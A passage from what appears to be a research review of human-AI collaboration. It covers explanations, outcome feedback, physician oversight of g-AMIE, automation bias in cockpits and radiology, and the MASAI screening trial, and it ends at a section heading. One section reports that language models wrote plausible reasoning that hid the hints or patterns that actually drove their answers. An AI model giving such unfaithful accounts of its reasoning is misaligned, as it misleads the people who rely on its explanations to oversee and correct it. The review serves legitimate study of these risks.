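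Another way to invite correction is to let people adjust an AI's recommendations. In three experiments, *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* found that people who could do this trusted the AI more, felt they understood it better and complied with it more. Greater compliance is an improvement only when the recommendation is right, so researchers should not count it as success by itself. The experiments also found that explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complex.

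### Explanations with outcome feedback

Even careful readers may not know how much to trust a convincing explanation until they have seen how often such explanations accompany wrong answers. They can learn this from outcome feedback, which shows them whether each answer was right. Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments omit this feedback, which has made human-AI pairs look worse than they could be.

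In re-analysing Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers, they recorded how much opportunity each had given people to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback in any condition, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effects. Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy as Hedges' *g*:

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
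|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which can be read much like confidence intervals. The clearest result, across 148 effects, is that people who received explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. The positive figure of 0.30, for people who received both explanations and feedback, comes from only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the evidence favoured a real difference by a factor of about 21. Where the AI gave no explanations, the evidence leaned slightly against feedback making any difference.

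Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. They note that most studies averaged performance over the whole session. Mistakes made before participants had learned much would lower that average, so the true benefit of feedback could be larger. In three datasets that recorded answers in order, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

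All of this evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. For example, Bansal and colleagues' experiment deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to the participants', which made synergy easier with or without feedback. It was one of only four feedback studies, out of ten, that used explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results did not change. But four studies are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of their other differences.

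The figure of 0.30 also does not show that the explanations produced the synergy. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback and achieved synergy whether or not they saw explanations. The re-analysis is stronger evidence that explanations without feedback are unlikely to produce synergy than that explanations with feedback are likely to. An experiment that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback could settle the question. It would not be difficult to run online but would be much harder in radiology, though a hospital could give its doctors feedback by training them on old cases with known outcomes.

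Where feedback is slow, a designer can instead tell people directly what the machine gets wrong. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, which reports two experiments, the second more demanding than the first. Participants performed a task requiring continuous control with an AI's support, and they did better when one specific weakness of the AI was explained to them. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, by contrast, had to work out the AI's weakness from highlighting spread over three cases. Explaining a weakness depends on developers knowing where their system fails, which is easier when its faults follow a pattern.

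### An AI that interviews and a doctor who signs

The strictest way to invite correction is to release nothing until a person has approved it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that must not offer the patient a diagnosis or treatment. After interviewing the patient, g-AMIE writes a structured note for a supervising doctor, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, its reasons, and a draft message to the patient. The supervisor can check the note against the full transcript, edit any part of it, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This arrangement delegates the interview to the machine but treats its diagnosis as advice. The reason is partly legal, because diagnoses and treatment plans for individual patients are regulated activities that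 a licensed professional has to approve (Stutz and Harris, 2025, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*).

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the patient was interviewed separately by the AI system g-AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, none of whom were allowed to give medical advice. Experienced doctors then supervised their work without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. With g-AMIE, the leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

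Comparing g-AMIE's notes before and after the supervisors edited them is more relevant to the question of partnership. Independent doctors rated both versions. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When the supervisors edited the early-career doctors' notes, they improved the diagnosis in 12. Editing g-AMIE's notes did not statistically significantly improve the appropriateness of its diagnoses or plans. The supervisors had less to add to g-AMIE's notes, which were better drafts, much as doctors did in the GPT-4 trials.

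Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the supervisors. The raters may have wanted different things from a note, since some edits were for billing or for the next doctor, and established standards for judging notes may not suit notes written by an AI. Supervisors also could not contact the patient, though they said in interviews that they had wanted to. They did reliably correct details that g-AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. In one potentially serious error, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A supervisor with access to the transcript can easily check for that kind of error by looking up what the patient said.

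The comparison between professions is less reliable. Doctors were not used to working under a ban on giving advice and had no special training in it, so Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates their performance. No group of doctors conducted ordinary consultations from start to finish. The study therefore gives some evidence of what a supervisor adds to this AI, but not of how the pair compares with a doctor working normally.

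### Displays in cockpits and control stations

Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem for longer, which they call automation transparency. A pilot who delegates flying to an autopilot needs to know what it is doing and what it will do next. Airliner displays therefore show which autopilot modes are active and which are armed to take over. This assumes that crews know the automation exists, but on the Boeing 737 MAX they did not know about one automated function.

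Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two kinds of cockpit display. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do about it. Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, and the command display reduced performance more than the status display did. A pilot who gets a description still has to choose the response, and while doing so may notice that the description does not match how the aircraft feels.

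In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues studied operators directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner recommended two plans and ranked them. The display showed the basic plans alone, the plans with the planner's reasoning, or the plans with both its reasoning and its uncertainty. The planner's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Operators made better decisions as the display showed more, without taking longer or reporting a greater workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of such experiments by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), reached a similarly hopeful conclusion.

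These results are more encouraging than those from medicine, and the design of the tasks may account for much of the difference. Mercado and colleagues' planner went wrong because it lacked information that the operators had, such as the commander's intentions. Seeing its reasoning let them notice what it had left out. Clinicians looking at a highlighted X-ray usually have no separate knowledge of what the image ought to show. Neither experiment reported how the automation would have performed on the whole task by itself, so they measured how the display changed human performance but did not test synergy.

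### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

A cockpit display can report an autopilot's actual mode because engineers wrote the rules that select it. Many current large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they generate this text the same way as any other, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it describes that computation.

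Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always the first. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that left out the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length, adding hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed a model's choice, the models mentioned it less than half the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

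A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it doesn't faithfully show how the model reached its answer. When a problem is too hard to solve in one go, the model depends on the steps it writes, as a person does when working out a drug dose on paper, and this makes the steps harder to fake. A doctor can also check much of what a model writes without knowing where it came from, such as whether the patient has the fever it cites. But the doctor cannot safely infer that the model ignored everything it left out. When GPT-4 copied doctors' diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial, its written analysis would not necessarily have shown that it had done so.

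An explanation does not seem to have to reflect how an AI chose its answer to convince people. Bansal and colleagues gave participants logic questions along with an AI's answers and arguments for those answers. The arguments came from a test-preparation book and one of the researchers, and had no connection with how the AI had chosen its answers. Yet participants who read an argument for a wrong answer were more likely to get the question wrong.

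## Experiments on monitoring and over-trust

A person can correct a machine's mistake only after noticing it. Most of the experiments on explanations asked people to judge each answer as it appeared. Pilots and radiologists, however, may work for hours with a system that is rarely wrong and gradually check it less, which psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

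### Why people check less

Checking a machine's answers takes effort, and it catches fewer errors as the machine improves. If each check takes two minutes and one answer in ten is wrong, a person finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. People who have other work will tend to turn their attention to that work instead. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct answers also expects the next one to be correct, which makes a rare error harder to recognise. People also defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

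Operators can have good reason to check automation less often. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers should call operators complacent only if they check less often than an ideal operator would. Even an ideal operator with several things to watch will miss some failures.

A more accurate machine can reduce uncorrected errors even if it makes people complacent. If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the person catches 80% of its errors, 2% of cases end in an uncorrected error. If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and the person now catches only 30% of the errors, the figure falls to 0.7%. But an improvement can increase uncorrected errors when the person was previously very careful. If the machine's error rate halves from 2% to 1% while the share of errors caught drops from 90% to 50%, uncorrected errors rise from 0.2% of cases to 0.5%.

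Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that result from over-trust. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue.

### Simulated flights and control rooms

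*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

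After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were catching about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the failures efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so those who missed failures while doing several tasks could evidently see them but were attending to other things. Some people in the constant groups had automation that often failed, which suggests that predictable behaviour may encourage complacency even when a system is unreliable. All the participants had automation, so the experiment could not show whether people would have done better without it.

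Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, made that comparison with 80 students in another simulated flight task. Everyone had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right. When it failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

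Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation occasionally failed to carry out an instruction, such as loading a new altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The simulator also produced a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. The study had no comparison group without the automation, so it shows that experts make these errors, but not how much worse the automation made their performance.

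In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) repeatedly asked fewer than 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator what they were thinking about. With more automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%, as the designers of cockpit automation had hoped. But the pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, as Werfelman (2015) notes in *Use It or Lose It*. When everything was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when it was going badly. Mind wandering may do no harm if the pilot's attention returns in time, and these percentages do not show how often it would fail to. However, investigators have attributed some accidents to poor monitoring.

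A research group in Berlin built a task that records every check an operator makes, which is a less crude measure of how carefully people check than asking them about their thoughts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnoses faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. Verifying most diagnoses takes two to four readings, so the researchers can tell whether an operator looked at everything necessary before accepting the aid's answer.

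In earlier experiments with this task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not made all the necessary checks, and only a minority of the participants who did make them all followed the wrong diagnosis. Errors of commission therefore often seem to begin as complacency. Manzey and colleagues' own experiments suggest two other ways they can arise. Some operators saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in.

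Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended repairs and one that carried out the repairs once the operator approved. The aids improved performance while they worked. Complacency and automation bias appeared at all three degrees of automation, so keeping the operator busier did not prevent them. This differs from Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on icing, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. Manzey's participants were 56 engineering students in Berlin with no previous experience of the task, and they may have had less basis than pilots for questioning a diagnosis.

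### Radiologists given wrong or missing flags

Experiments in medicine have found some of the largest effects. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, believing that an AI had suggested a category for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

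| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

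The gap between the columns does not measure harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the left-hand column, and nobody knows how many of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and that the study's figures cannot be applied directly to practice. A real screening tool may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, or in less obvious ways.

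The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table held across all 40, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. The two less experienced groups would then have done better by copying every suggestion. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave the wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right.

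Taib, Partridge and colleagues supplied the missing unaided comparison in *Automation bias in action*. They tested a commercially available AI with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. Cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports the results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had not flagged. On those 14, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The AI alone would have found none of them, so readers using it did better than the AI alone but much worse than they had unaided.

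The readers also looked slightly less carefully at the missed cancers. Their gaze settled 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, and each look lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Readers may have looked at a tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, which would match what happened to some of Manzey and colleagues' operators. AI can also shift attention within an image. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

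Some of the lost sensitivity could result from sound reasoning. A radiologist might put the chance of cancer at 30% and use an AI that misses 10% of cancers and correctly leaves 90% of healthy scans unflagged. If the AI flags nothing, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance to about 5%. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would then clear some patients with cancer, and would look careless in a study that counted only those patients. Taib and colleagues' cases, however, had an unusual mix. The AI had flagged nothing in 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) and 6 of the 20 healthy scans (30%), so the absence of a flag was almost useless as evidence. Readers who expected the AI to perform as it would in ordinary screening would have relied too much on the absence of a flag.

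False alarms did less damage. On healthy scans that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. The flags came with scores out of 100, and a low score may have reassured a reader who was already suspicious. On one healthy scan with flags scored 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked a cancer when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Because all the readers worked unaided first, some of the change could be due to practice.

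Doctors do correct many errors of commission in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Under full automation, all of the wrong diagnoses would have stood. But the figures cover only cases where the computer was wrong, and a full comparison would also count the correct diagnoses that clinicians rejected.

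### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's wrong answers can be as fluently argued as its right ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group had the model's ordinary recommendations. The other had recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

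The physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 7 to 21). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

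In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that this loss is the ordinary effect of bad information and not a bias specific to machines. A doctor who reads a mistaken laboratory report or hears a mistaken opinion from a colleague will also do worse. To show that doctors trust machines too much, a trial would have to give a third group the same errors and attribute them to a human expert. Qazi and colleagues' trial had no such group, so it does not establish that over-trust in machines caused the loss.

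The loss matters just as much to patients even if the objection is right. A hospital that introduces a language model also introduces its errors, and the trial suggests that 20 hours of training is not enough for doctors to filter them out. The objection is also less persuasive against some of the older experiments. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment could see gauges that they knew were accurate, but followed the aid anyway. However, nobody tested whether they would have deferred just as readily to a human co-pilot who contradicted the gauges.

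Both groups in Qazi and colleagues' trial had access to AI, so the trial does not show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. Whether the AI helped overall would depend on how often its advice was correct.

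### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice they should follow. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it. It is strongest among highly trained experts. For example, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave an accurate AI's predictions too little weight.

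False alarms can lead people to ignore even an accurate warning system. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that an alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It sounds for 9 of the 10 diseased patients and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. Because the disease is so rare, only about 15% of alarms are real. A doctor who investigates each alarm will usually find no disease and may begin to ignore them, and so miss the nine patients it correctly identified.

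Trust also seems easier to lose than to gain. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a failure of the aid affected participants more than a period of reliable performance did. A few memorable mistakes might therefore make a doctor reject a system that is usually right.

Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that the same person can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. Making people more sceptical of all AI advice can therefore do harm. For example, a person might always follow an AI that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If a warning makes them reject one recommendation in ten at random, they will on average correct one error in every 100 cases and introduce nine.

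### Tested remedies

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) taught people about automation bias before a simulated flight. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A recommendation can prompt people to remember the lesson and check it, but they have no such prompt when the machine flags no problem. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. A second person may watch the automation no more closely than the first, especially if each expects the other to do it.

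Letting people experience failures may work better than warning them. Manzey and colleagues report that operators checked an aid less thoroughly if it had never failed during their training. A hospital could apply this by planting test cases with known errors among a doctor's ordinary work. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted cases would also measure how many errors doctors catch, but the hospital would need to intercept any mistaken decision before it affected a patient. However, Manzey and colleagues' evidence concerns failures during training, and it does not show how long the extra care lasts or whether doctors would also begin to reject good advice.

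Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught many more failures when reliability varied, but no airline would deliberately make its automation less reliable. Giving the task back to the person for a while is more practical. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people who took over the monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Periods of manual work may also help preserve skills.

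Holding people accountable has reduced errors among students, but not consistently among professionals. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Telling professional pilots that they are accountable may add little because responsibility is already part of their job.

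Doctors responded similarly in Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The experiment randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

| Responsibility for the diagnosis | Correct final diagnoses |
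|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the result was not statistically significant. Prompts shown when the physician and the AI disagreed raised accuracy by 12.5 points (interval 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu suggest that such prompts reduce automation bias by making physicians verify the AI's answer. But physicians who received them also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. The cases came from a medical licensing examination, on which the model may well have outperformed the physicians, so the prompts could have worked by making physicians less reluctant to follow good advice.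 Separate results for right and wrong AI answers would show which explanation is right. The prompts also don't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, and Liu and Wu warn that physicians might learn to ignore the prompts.

The think-first designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance, but they also led people to reject some good advice. A warning that appears mainly on doubtful answers might avoid that problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation.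 The researchers calculated these scores and colours by averaging ratings from three language models. The group that saw them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light may have helped just by marking which answers were wrong. Other language models may be much better at finding errors that a researcher has inserted than errors they would have made themselves. If all the models make the same mistake about a disease, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more likely to accept it.

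## AI in clinical service: trials and programme data

In most experiments on over-trust, researchers chose the cases and supplied far more wrong answers than a working system would give. Trials in clinical service use ordinary patients, so disease is as rare as usual and the doctors' decisions have consequences. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, and researchers have tested AI in both using randomised trials. In breast screening, they have also come close to comparing humans alone, AI alone, and both together.

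### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes a lot of specialist time, and many countries have too few breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could reduce the work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results by the time its final results appeared.

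Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. A program called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those scored 10.
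3. The radiologists know the score from the start but first examine the images without any marks. If the score is 8 or higher, they then switch on marks that show the suspicious areas.
4. They clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer the case to a meeting at which two radiologists decide together. Their instructions are to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the AI has made an obvious mistake.

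The procedure combines delegation with advice. A fixed rule sets how many radiologists read each mammogram, and they receive the score and marks as advice but make every final decision. The designers showed radiologists the scores to bias them in a useful direction. Knowing that cancer is very rare among low-scoring mammograms and common among high-scoring ones should lead them to raise fewer false alarms in the first group and overlook fewer cancers in the second. Radiologists look at the unmarked images first, which resembles the think-first designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, except that these radiologists already know the score.

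Lång and colleagues carried out a safety analysis after about 80,000 women had joined. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1. The cancers were very unevenly spread across the scores:

| Risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
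| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they had 85% of the cancers found, so the second radiologist spent time on the group with the most cancers. American data show a similar concentration. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (2026), Miglioretti reports that the 2% of mammograms with the highest AI scores in a Sacramento registry accounted for half of all cancers found by screening. These figures count only the cancers that screening detected, not those that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

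Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported detection and workload for the whole trial. The last row of the table comes from the two-year follow-up:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
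| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. However, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, and about half of the increase in in situ cancers was in the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive.

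### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

A programme can find more cancers without making women healthier if the extra cancers are mostly harmless. The main outcome of MASAI was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Some interval cancers grow too fast for any earlier scan to have shown them, but 20% to 30% had highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers sooner, the interval cancer rate should fall.

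Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, or a ratio above 1.2. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met this criterion. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, which they had judged tolerable given the reduction in work.

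Non-inferiority is a weaker claim than a reduction. To show that AI-supported screening led to fewer interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1, but it ranged from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The press text reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) still said that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% is the difference between 82 cancers and 93, which could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes it as nonsignificant.

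The trial found a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Many of these women would presumably have been diagnosed at a later screening, and a few might never have needed a diagnosis. Earlier treatment may well have helped the others, but only later screening rounds can show whether the AI group goes on to have fewer advanced cancers.

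The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging because such cancers are the most important to prevent, but Gommers and colleagues only describe them and do not test them statistically.

### What radiologists added in MASAI

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists without it, so it shows augmentation of a reading team, with much less human work. It cannot show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. If AI alone had found 350 cancers with fewer false alarms, the radiologists would have made the result worse, and the trial's main results would not have revealed this.

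Despite their instructions, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk band. Hernström and colleagues argue that this shows why radiologists should have the final decision, since recalling everyone the AI flagged would have produced many more false alarms. That is probably right for this band, but the women the radiologists cleared had no biopsy, so it isn't known how many of them had cancer at the time. A system working alone could also use a different recall threshold.

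According to ecancer, Gommers said that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologist Wendie Berg told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the result was an excellent case for replacing a human double reader. These statements are compatible, because the trial supports removing the second radiologist from most readings but provides no direct evidence about removing the first. Some Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted AI, largely because of staff shortages. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* lists further randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK.

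### AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD

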